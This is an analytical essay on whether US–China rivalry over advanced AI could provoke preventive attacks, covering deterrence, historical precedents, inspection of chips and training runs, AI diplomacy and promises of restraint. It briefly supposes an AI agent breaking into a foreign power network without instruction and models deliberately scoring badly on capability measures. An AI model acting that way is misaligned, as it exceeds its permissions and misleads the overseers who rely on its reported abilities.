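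Under his strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would support the promise with transparency and cooperation against shared dangers. The United States would also collect the best possible intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience, which means protecting and dispersing AI facilities, strengthening essential services against attack, and keeping the ability to retaliate. These measures are meant to make waiting safer, as protecting missiles does.

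Mueller, one of those who warned about a hair trigger, later proposed a related strategy with David Frelinger. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr admits that perceptions matter as much as reality, and that leaders who expect a sudden transition might still attack. He also concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. His plan calls for close knowledge of Chinese AI but also recommends hiding and dispersing American facilities. If China did the same, each country would be harder to attack but also harder to understand. A government that already feared its rival would seek dominance could mistake the concealment for preparation.

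### A threshold that others could see

Both approaches would be safer if governments could recognise the dangerous point before a rival reached it. MIRI proposes acting much earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can observe these more easily than a secret model's abilities, and an early limit leaves more time to respond, but it would also delay useful AI.

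An early limit on computing would work only if developers could not get around it. More efficient methods, like those behind DeepSeek's R1, could let developers do more with the same amount of computing, so a limit that seemed safe one year could be too high the next. Governments would have to lower the limit as methods improved, and they would need to know about methods that companies keep secret.

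Hendrycks and Khoja favour checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Location checks could reveal a hidden stockpile, and inspections might show whether a data centre was serving customers or training a new model. In Arnold's cloud computing example, the Americans would need to know which. Suppose an inspection would find evidence of a real bid 80% of the time and never raised a false alarm. If it found nothing, the Americans should lower their estimate of the chance of a real bid from 21% to 5%, well below the level at which they would attack.

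The main difficulty is getting the rival to admit inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand access. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it could detect only through inspections. The state could threaten the rival's other property instead, but the rival would have reason to resist such blackmail, and anything it disclosed under duress would need careful checking. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will accept verification once they see that the alternative is an opaque race in which everyone fears attack. Iran's case suggests that the order of attack and inspection matters, since inspectors lost track of its uranium after the bombing of June 2025.

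## Would fear of a rival's AI lead to an attack?

Governments have very rarely started wars because they expected a rival to attack first. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three in which the attacker struck mainly because it thought it would soon be attacked. These preemptive wars were the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

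### Three preemptive wars out of 67

In October 1950, American troops crossed into North Korea and advanced towards the Yalu River. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if they crossed, but officials in Washington thought he was bluffing. Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu on 19 October. Chinese leaders feared an American invasion, though not necessarily an immediate one. Peng Dehuai, who commanded the Chinese force, argued that if the Americans held the Yalu, they could find a pretext to invade China at any time. Mao Zedong also wanted to save a communist neighbour.

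All three cases are debatable because the attackers had mixed motives. Germany in 1914 worried mainly about Russia's future army, and Israel in 1967 worried about what Nasser would gain if it did nothing. The count might fall to zero under a stricter definition of preemptive war, and it would rise above three if the definition included any war in which fear of attack played some part.

Reiter's count gives the share of wars that were preemptive, not the chance that a frightened government will strike. That chance depends on how often leaders seriously feared an imminent attack. If they did in 30 crises, three preemptive wars would mean that one in ten of those crises ended in preemption, and if they did in 300, one in a hundred. Even a low rate is only limited reassurance about nuclear weapons, because a single nuclear war would be catastrophic.

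Fear of a rival's AI would mostly be fear of what the rival could do later, so preventive wars are a better comparison, and preventive motives are more common. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Copeland, whom they cite, argues that major wars typically begin when a dominant power expects to decline. But preventive wars are hard to count, because many governments that start a war for other reasons also expect their position to worsen if they wait.

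### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for an attack on an AI project. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two countries had fought before, if the suspected state was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged.

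Governments have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme and then held back. American officials discussed destroying China's programme before its first test in 1964. In 1969 a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites, and in 1994 American officials drew up plans to bomb a North Korean reactor. But Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States have since bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

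Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have them. These attacks are therefore better evidence that a nuclear power might bomb a weaker country's AI project than that the United States or China would bomb the other's.

### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether rapid progress towards AGI could tempt states into preventive war, leaving aside whether such progress will happen. After considering three scenarios, they concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised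 version, reached the same conclusions.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that AI will cause a preventive war, and several of their reasons support the first conclusion. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless.

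A possible explanation for the second conclusion is that a state that already has AGI is in a better position to attack, even though a state without it has more to fear. The state with AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state that is behind must rely on a forecast. The leading state may also have new weapons that lead it to expect fewer losses in a war.

These advantages could matter more than the difference in what is at stake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state that is behind would lose 100 if its rival achieved dominance and 40 by going to war. It thinks the rival's project has a 50% chance of success and an attack would have a 50% chance of stopping it. Attacking would prevent an average loss of 25, which is less than the 40 it would lose in a war, so it holds back. A state with a monopoly might lose only 50 if its rival caught up. But if it thinks the rival has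 an 80% chance of catching up and an attack has an 80% chance of preventing that, attacking would prevent an average loss of 32. It would attack if it expected to lose only 20 in a war, but would hold back if the rival's nuclear forces kept that loss at 40.

The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not fight to preserve it. It had few bombs at first, and its officials felt little urgency because they expected the monopoly to last years longer than it did. Underestimating the Soviet Union may have helped keep the peace. A government that knew its lead in AI would last only a few months might feel much more pressure to act.

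### What leaders believe

A leader deciding whether to attack has only estimates of these gains and losses. A leader who believes that AGI would give someone dominance has just as much reason to attack if that belief is wrong. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, similarly argues that deterrence depends less on how fast AGI is approaching, or what it will do, than on what decision-makers expect. He makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

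Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts think AGI might give a state: weapons others could not defend against, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A leader who thought a rival was about to gain any of these might fear for their own state's survival.

Other beliefs would discourage an attack. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first if they expected China to put it to better use. They would then want to steal American research, so sabotaging it would be counterproductive. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

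A RAND exercise offers some evidence of how much such beliefs matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had to respond to AGI, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, and the participants did not have to live with the consequences of their advice. But bypassing procedures would also remove checks that can catch mistakes, as one did when it stopped American forces from boarding the Chinese ship in 2026.

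The newsletter Import AI saw a dilemma in the RAND study on preventive attack, because experts who convince governments that AI will change the world may also give them a reason to attack a rival's project. But Rendall and colleagues point out that complacency about AI, which makes preventive war less likely, may also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of it.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

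James Fearon, whose theory of why rational states fight appears earlier, argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that AGI would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do that, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that disarmed the rival or a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks both are unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. If a rival had 100 such targets and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37%. Raising that to 90% would require 99.9% reliability against each target. Nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon adds that the defender could use decoys and make some decisions at random. Even a superintelligent AI could not predict where a general would send his forces if he decided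 by tossing a coin in private.

A perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a state can deliver a nuclear bomb in other ways. Fearon notes that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices too. American missile defences also appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

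Fearon also points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Even a country that AGI had made vastly richer could not safely conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear forces. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk may win even if it is weaker. If he is right, the fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage is largely a misperception, and countries have much less reason to race for AGI or to attack a rival to stop it from building AGI.

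This would reassure only leaders who accepted Fearon's argument. Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to become useless. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would think the gain worth the risk. He worries more that, in an intense crisis, each side might fear that the other is about to attack and so be tempted to strike first.

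Outside a crisis, a frightened government has safer options than attacking. Its nuclear forces still work today, though it fears that it may not be able to threaten retaliation later. An attack would expose it to its rival's retaliation immediately. It could instead build more submarines or hide its launchers better, as the United States did during the missile gap. Fearon acknowledges that these measures can be expensive and sometimes dangerous.

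Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what superintelligence could not do. They suggest that people asking whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They also argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon answers that if people may imagine AI having any power at all, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it immediately, everywhere. That is a good reason not to base policy on unlimited speculation, but it does not show that the feared powers are impossible.

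### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps, who also worked on the study of attacks on nuclear programmes, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments will know that their rivals are making progress but not how much, or what those rivals intend to do with it. In her essay in the RAND and Perry World House collection, she compares this period to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and faced repeated crises. She concludes that moving quickly, with enough openness for rivals to follow each other's progress, could be safer than prolonging the uncertainty.

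Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent misunderstandings. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions before imposing them. If rival governments' systems made similar forecasts, their leaders would have a common basis for negotiation. She admits that such systems could still invent facts or reinforce mistaken assumptions, particularly if leaders treated their answers as neutral truth.

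Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that speed is dangerous because companies under pressure to move fast cut corners on safety and security. He notes that they sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. He expects governments to face similar pressure as they adopt AI for national security.

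Brundage also thinks the usual reasons to expect that states won't strike first are weaker for AI. The Cold War became fairly stable only after the superpowers spent years on strategic doctrine, diplomacy and confidence-building measures. AI could change the balance of power between two states in weeks or months, or their leaders could believe it had. A state might then attack on incomplete information because it thought its last chance was passing. Brundage calls this preemptive war, although it would usually be preventive.

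He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems on both sides respond to each other too quickly for people to intervene, and compares it to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Mueller assumes that wars do not start by accident, and considers the historical evidence for this strong. But that evidence comes from wars in which people had time to decide, so it may be a poor guide to what automated forces would do.

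Whether a faster race makes an attack less likely depends on how much it raises the risk each year. If the uncertain period lasts 20 years and the risk of an attack is 1% a year, the total risk is about 18%. A faster race that lasts five years at the same annual risk reduces the total to about 5%. But if the faster race raises the annual risk to 4%, the total is about 18% again. Nobody knows the real figures, so neither Kreps nor Brundage can settle the matter by the length of the race alone.

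Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how long the period of uncertainty will last. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will be able to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the period will be short whatever governments choose. Governments would have the speed Kreps recommends but not necessarily the openness, because companies in a close race have reasons to hide their progress.

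### Reasons to expect an attack

The commitment problem gives the strongest reason to expect an attack. A state's rivals might be happy to let it build superintelligence if they could be sure it would share the benefits and respect their independence. Without that assurance, they may prefer to fight while they still can. Delaney thought China would probably expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence. Even so, China might not be willing to risk nuclear war to prevent that loss.

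If people who want their country to race think the winner will be able to dominate everyone else, they should expect the other side to have a powerful reason to stop them. The other side won't have that reason if its nuclear weapons will still protect it, but then winning the race matters less.

Rendall and colleagues accept that states may take enormous risks to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. They think a government would be especially likely to take such risks if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Clear evidence would remove one of the main reasons for restraint, the suspicion that superintelligence is science fiction.

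A war might also grow out of an existing dispute. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. AI would then be one motive among several, as fear of attack was in 1914 and 1967. Mueller notes that during a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to pressure or weaken its opponent, even if AI had not caused the war.

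Agreed rules would not remove the danger of a mistaken attack, because governments could still misjudge whether a rival had broken them. Brundage wants common safety standards for advanced AI, enforced in extreme cases by the threat of military action. He distinguishes this from a first strike because the attackers would be responding to a violation of clear standards. But the United States also cited UN resolutions when it invaded Iraq in 2003, and it was wrong about Iraq's weapons.

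### Attacks short of war

Even if war is unlikely, smaller attacks may not be. Mueller's definition of preventive attack includes cyberattacks and sabotage as well as missile strikes. An attacker could target a laboratory, a chip factory, a power line or the AI model itself, or could threaten or assassinate researchers. Supporters of MAIM would rely on the less violent of these methods to stop a dangerous project.

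Better defences may not deter an attacker who has little to lose by trying. Suppose an attacker expects to lose 1 unit by launching a cyberattack, including through possible retaliation, and the attack has a 2% chance of preventing a loss of 100 units. The expected benefit is 2 units, so the attacker has reason to try even though the attack will almost certainly fail. To deter it, the defender would have to reduce the chance of success below 1% or increase the attacker's expected loss. Protecting one laboratory might not be enough, because the attacker could target a less protected supplier or power station instead.

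A threat of retaliation could discourage the attack, but only if the attacker believed that the victim would know whom to punish. Unlike a missile strike, a damaged training run might look like a technical fault. A government could also mistake a real fault for sabotage. If it then retaliated, two governments that had both wanted to avoid a war could end up attacking each other.

### Whether ignorance makes attack more likely

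Poor knowledge of a rival's AI can either encourage an attack or prevent one. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the abstract of a RAND paper as republished by Argentina's defence university, allows for both. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how sure a government needs to be before it acts, and it may need much less certainty to order sabotage than to launch missiles.

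Suppose that one in ten Chinese computing projects is a real attempt to gain dominance, and that American leaders know this but cannot tell which ones are. They would sabotage a project if they put the chance that it is such an attempt above 5%, but would launch missiles only if they put it above 50%. Since they put the chance at 10% for every project, they sabotage all of them, including the nine in ten that are harmless, and never launch missiles.

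Now suppose American leaders acquire intelligence that detects 90% of the dangerous projects and raises a false alarm about 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, it produces 90 genuine alarms and 45 false ones. A project that triggers an alarm has a 67% chance of being dangerous, and one that doesn't has about a 1% chance. The leaders now leave 865 projects alone, but they have reason to launch missiles at the other 135, a third of which are harmless. Better information has made sabotage much less common but missile strikes more common.

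The result changes if leaders already believe, wrongly, that 60% of Chinese projects are attempts to gain dominance. Without any intelligence, they would have reason to launch missiles at every project, and nine in ten of their targets would be harmless. With the same intelligence as before, they would lower their estimate to 14% for any project that raised no alarm, and they would spare those 865 of the 1,000. Ignorance of a rival's AI is therefore most likely to cause a war when leaders are already convinced that the rival wants to dominate them.

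## Dialogue, disclosure and restraint as ways to reduce the fear

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Better communication can correct a false belief about what a rival is doing now. It does less to ease fears about the future, because a state that is open about its AI today may still exploit the power it gains later. Some researchers therefore want governments to go further by allowing inspections, publishing what their models can do, or giving guarantees about how they would use a lead.

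### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi first agreed to official talks on AI in May, during Trump's visit to China, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American side and pressed for a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

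After Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, both governments published the results, the Americans in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026) and the Chinese in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026). Their wording on AI is almost identical, except that the American version calls the technology "super intelligence", or "SI", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to use this name, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The name could cause confusion because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so an official might be unsure whether an "SI incident" includes an accident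 with an ordinary chatbot.

Neither government explained which incidents would justify an alert. In mid-November they still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

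Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication about safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue, the channel or military AI.

Bessent gave a fuller version the next day, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

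| Commitment | Date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | White House statement under President Biden |
| Talks on the risks and benefits of AI | September 2026 | Both governments' written summaries |
| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Both governments' written summaries |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | September 2026 | China's written summary, which promises it "as soon as possible" |
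| AI to stay under human control | September and November 2026 | China's written accounts |
| No major military action by AI alone | November 2026 | Bessent's interview |

The two November accounts do not contradict each other, since Xi's general phrase about human control could cover military AI. But only one side has described the understanding, and only aloud. Nobody has defined a "major" military action or said whether a commander who approves a target chosen by AI counts as being involved. People gave all the orders when American forces prepared to board the Chinese ship, so the rule would not have prevented that mistake.

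### How confidence-building measures work

The September agreement limits neither country's AI and has no enforcement or verification system. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) therefore treats it as a set of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make a state's actions easier for a rival to interpret, and thinks it makes little sense to judge it as arms control. She looks to the Cold War for guidance.

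The best-known example of dialogue to reduce the fear of attack is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct link. It carried written messages instead of speech, to give translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think.

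During the Six-Day War, the hotline made it easier for the United States to explain its actions to Moscow, but it also carried threats. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Sinai coast, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. Soviet commanders might have thought the Americans were joining the war, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

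In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed each other closely, pretended to attack and sometimes collided. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the two navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships or manoeuvre dangerously near their formations. They also agreed on signals, advance notice of dangerous exercises, and a yearly meeting at which officers could go through complaints. Serious incidents became less common, although the agreement did not reduce the size of either navy. The rules worked better against accidents than against deliberate acts. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the Americans' right to sail there.

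A message is more reassuring the less likely an attacker would be to send it. Suppose a government sees a rival's troops moving and puts the chance of an attack at 20%. The rival calls to say that it is only holding an exercise. A peaceful rival would always say this, but an attacker would also say it 80% of the time, so the estimate should fall only to 17%. Suppose instead that the rival had announced the exercise three weeks earlier and invited observers. An attacker would be much less willing to do that, because it would lose surprise. If an attacker would do it only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 2%.

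### What carries over to AI

Lonergan finds that the United States and China have reasons both to compete and to cooperate, because each wants the military advantages of AI but worries about its role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China's government warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage trust. Lonergan thinks the Cold War offers some guidance, but that today's rivalry and the nature of AI create new difficulties and opportunities.

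A channel like the hotline would be most useful after an accident. Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company breaks into a Chinese power company's network without being told to. China would see only the intrusion. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, too, only the side that had an accident learned that it was one. The US government could use the channel to explain what had happened and help China stop the agent. But a government that had ordered the attack might offer the same explanation, so the US would need to give evidence, such as a record of the agent's instructions and actions. That record might also reveal how the company's systems work.

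The Incidents at Sea agreement is harder to copy for AI. A captain could see whether a Soviet ship had come too close, but nobody outside a laboratory can see most AI accidents. China would have to rely on the US government to report them, and the company involved might not have told the government. Rules about actions that cross borders would be somewhat easier to monitor. For instance, the two sides could promise never to let AI agents probe each other's nuclear command networks, although the victim of a probe might still struggle to prove who was behind it.

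Both sides also have to be willing to use a communication channel. American and Chinese defence officials have had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have long suspected that better safety arrangements would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. The promised memorandum on crisis communication would help only if China became more willing to talk during a crisis, when refusing to talk is most tempting as a form of protest.

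Talks about AI could prevent a mistaken response to an accident or an exercise. But even perfect communication would not solve the commitment problem, because talks could not bind whichever country later pulled ahead. Germany faced the same problem in 1914, and an assurance from Russia could not have solved it.

### Why AI is difficult to inspect

Arms control might offer firmer guarantees, but in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" where arms control rarely works. They compare AI with nuclear technology, which is used in a narrow part of the economy and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment without learning much about the rest of a country's industry.

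AI is used throughout the economy, and its military and civilian uses often look the same. The same model could plan deliveries for a supermarket or supplies for an army. To tell the difference, an inspector might have to examine a developer's data, code and instructions to the model, which would expose both commercial and military secrets. An inspector who copied the model's weights would give the rival the technology itself. An inspection strict enough to catch cheating could therefore harm the inspected state more than the agreement helped it, while a less intrusive one would leave its rival suspicious.

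Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to control AI itself. Leading states and companies would form a kind of cartel and require military systems to have features that set them apart, such as watermarks that others can check, separate hardware or special safety procedures. To encourage companies to join, governments might pay more for approved systems, help with compliance costs and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets.

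Marking military AI systems could reduce some errors caused by the security dilemma. A government that could recognise a rival's military systems would have less reason to assume that every new data centre was part of a weapons programme. But armed forces already use commercial models, so the cartel would have to separate military and civilian uses of the same technology. A state planning to cheat could also run an unmarked civilian model on the eve of a war. The commitment problem is more serious, because the advantage that rivals fear most would come from general ability. A civilian system that could design better versions of itself could change the balance of power before anybody gave it a military task.

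### Checking chips and training runs

Some technical methods might let inspectors learn one fact without seeing everything else. The simplest is to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into its hardware. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 km away. The chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated location software that used reply times.

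Inspectors who know where a chip is still need a way to check what it is doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that developers should keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training and check that the results matched the snapshots. Shavit and two colleagues tested checks of this kind on language models and detected many ways of faking the record. However, repeating a computation on different chips gives slightly different results, so inspectors must allow some margin of error, and cheats may try to keep their discrepancies within it.

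Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer uses 1% of its chips for a secret training run, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one used in that run. But this holds only if they have a complete list of the developer's chips, and a government that wanted to cheat would start by keeping some off the list. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad also make a complete list hard to compile.

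Verification methods could help with the commitment problem if two states had agreed to limit their computing, because each could see a violation before the other gained much from it. They would do little if the states had agreed only to report their activities, because a state that saw its rival pulling ahead might still be unable to stop it.

### Publishing what a model can do

In late 2026 two American companies discussed another kind of disclosure. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

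Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the first word of a two-word phrase a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the model's typical probability per word. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it gives one number that does not depend on exam questions, which models soon learn to answer.

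On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for completing tasks.

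Cheap further training with reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's R1 much better at reasoning than V3, the model it came from, but the two might have differed little in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A foreign government that relied on perplexity could miss this kind of improvement. If developers could also make a model score badly on purpose, a poor score would prove very little about its abilities.

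Honestly reported scores for unreleased models would still help outsiders estimate what capabilities laboratories have not made public. They would also help an attacker less than Corona's satellite photographs did, because a score doesn't show where a model's weights are stored.

Disclosure calms a rival only if the truth is less frightening than what the rival already believes. Suppose China thinks that America's private lead in AI is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, an average of six. Proof that the lead is four months would reassure China, but proof that it is eleven would make China more afraid. In 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told the world, accurately, how strong American nuclear forces were, which may have encouraged Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba.

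Silence can also become frightening once disclosure is normal. Suppose the American lead could be at most twelve months, and the United States would publish any lead shorter than six. China should conclude from silence that the lead is between six and twelve months, or nine on average. An American government with an eight-month lead would then also have reason to publish, making silence even more alarming. If everybody reasoned this way, only a government with the largest possible lead would stay silent. Companies also keep quiet to protect their methods, so silence does not prove a large lead, but a suspicious rival may treat it as proof.

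The effect of disclosure also depends on the rival, since proof of weakness would reassure a frightened rival but might tempt an aggressive one to attack. In either case, disclosure can remove a commitment problem that rests on a mistaken belief, such as fear of a lead that does not exist. But if the lead is real and growing, accurate figures only confirm the rival's fear.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

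In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals even if it did gain such a lead. They define restraint as deciding not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make it easy to do so, and they call using AI to make such a threat "trampling". They object that Hendrycks and Khoja, who had written that states could not trust each other with superintelligence, did not consider whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

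Reassurance from the United States could prevent a Chinese attack even if some doubt remained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage, a 40% chance that the United States will gain that advantage, and a 50% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. Multiplied together, these give a 10% risk. If China would attack at 8% or more, the United States could prevent war by lowering only the last figure to 30%, which would reduce the overall risk to 6%. Reassurance might also need to last only until China caught up.

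A partial guarantee would also have been enough in the earlier example of a commitment problem. There, the stronger state fought because its growing rival would concede no more than 40 of the 100 at stake in the second year. A firm guarantee of slightly more than 50 would have made peace the better choice for the stronger state and still left its rival with nearly half.

Making the guarantee firm is the hard part. One method, which political scientists call tying hands, is for a government to make a promise that it would suffer for breaking. Suppose breaking it would mean losing trade and trust worth 50. That would stop a government that expected to gain 30 by breaking its word, but not one that expected to gain 1,000 from lasting dominance. An aggressive government would also have good reason to make the promise, since it could then build its AI in peace.

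Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that restrains the United States today may be trivial once AI has made the country much richer and stronger. The usual penalties for breaking a promise might also disappear. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and countries that the United States dominated would have little chance to retaliate.

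The second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. A sincere president may lose the next election, or may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. China could therefore believe an American president's assurances of restraint and still fear his successor. In 2018, for example, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran that Barack Obama's government had negotiated three years earlier.

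Actions that make trampling difficult or impossible would address the commitment problem more directly, because they would not depend on anyone's future goodwill. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees. The measures they consider include changes to who may authorise the use of powerful AI, rules on other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how models should behave, and hardware that keeps AI from having certain capabilities. They regard ideas such as escrow arrangements and automatic degradation as more speculative.

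A rule written into a model reassures a rival only if the rival can confirm that the rule exists, that it works, and that the United States has no second model without it. Patell and Guest's proposal therefore faces the same inspection problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Patell and Guest concede that credible restraint would be difficult, and might require technical breakthroughs as well as new policies, if everyone were certain that the United States alone would gain overwhelming power. They think it is more feasible while rivals remain unsure of American capabilities and intentions.

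Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, even if it meant making concessions to an adversary, because it would make a preventive war less likely. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes gave up a better chance of winning a nuclear war for the sake of stability. They also expect rivals to worry about private companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power. A promise by the White House might therefore mean little to China unless it also covered what American companies were building.

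### Preparing to ride out the transition

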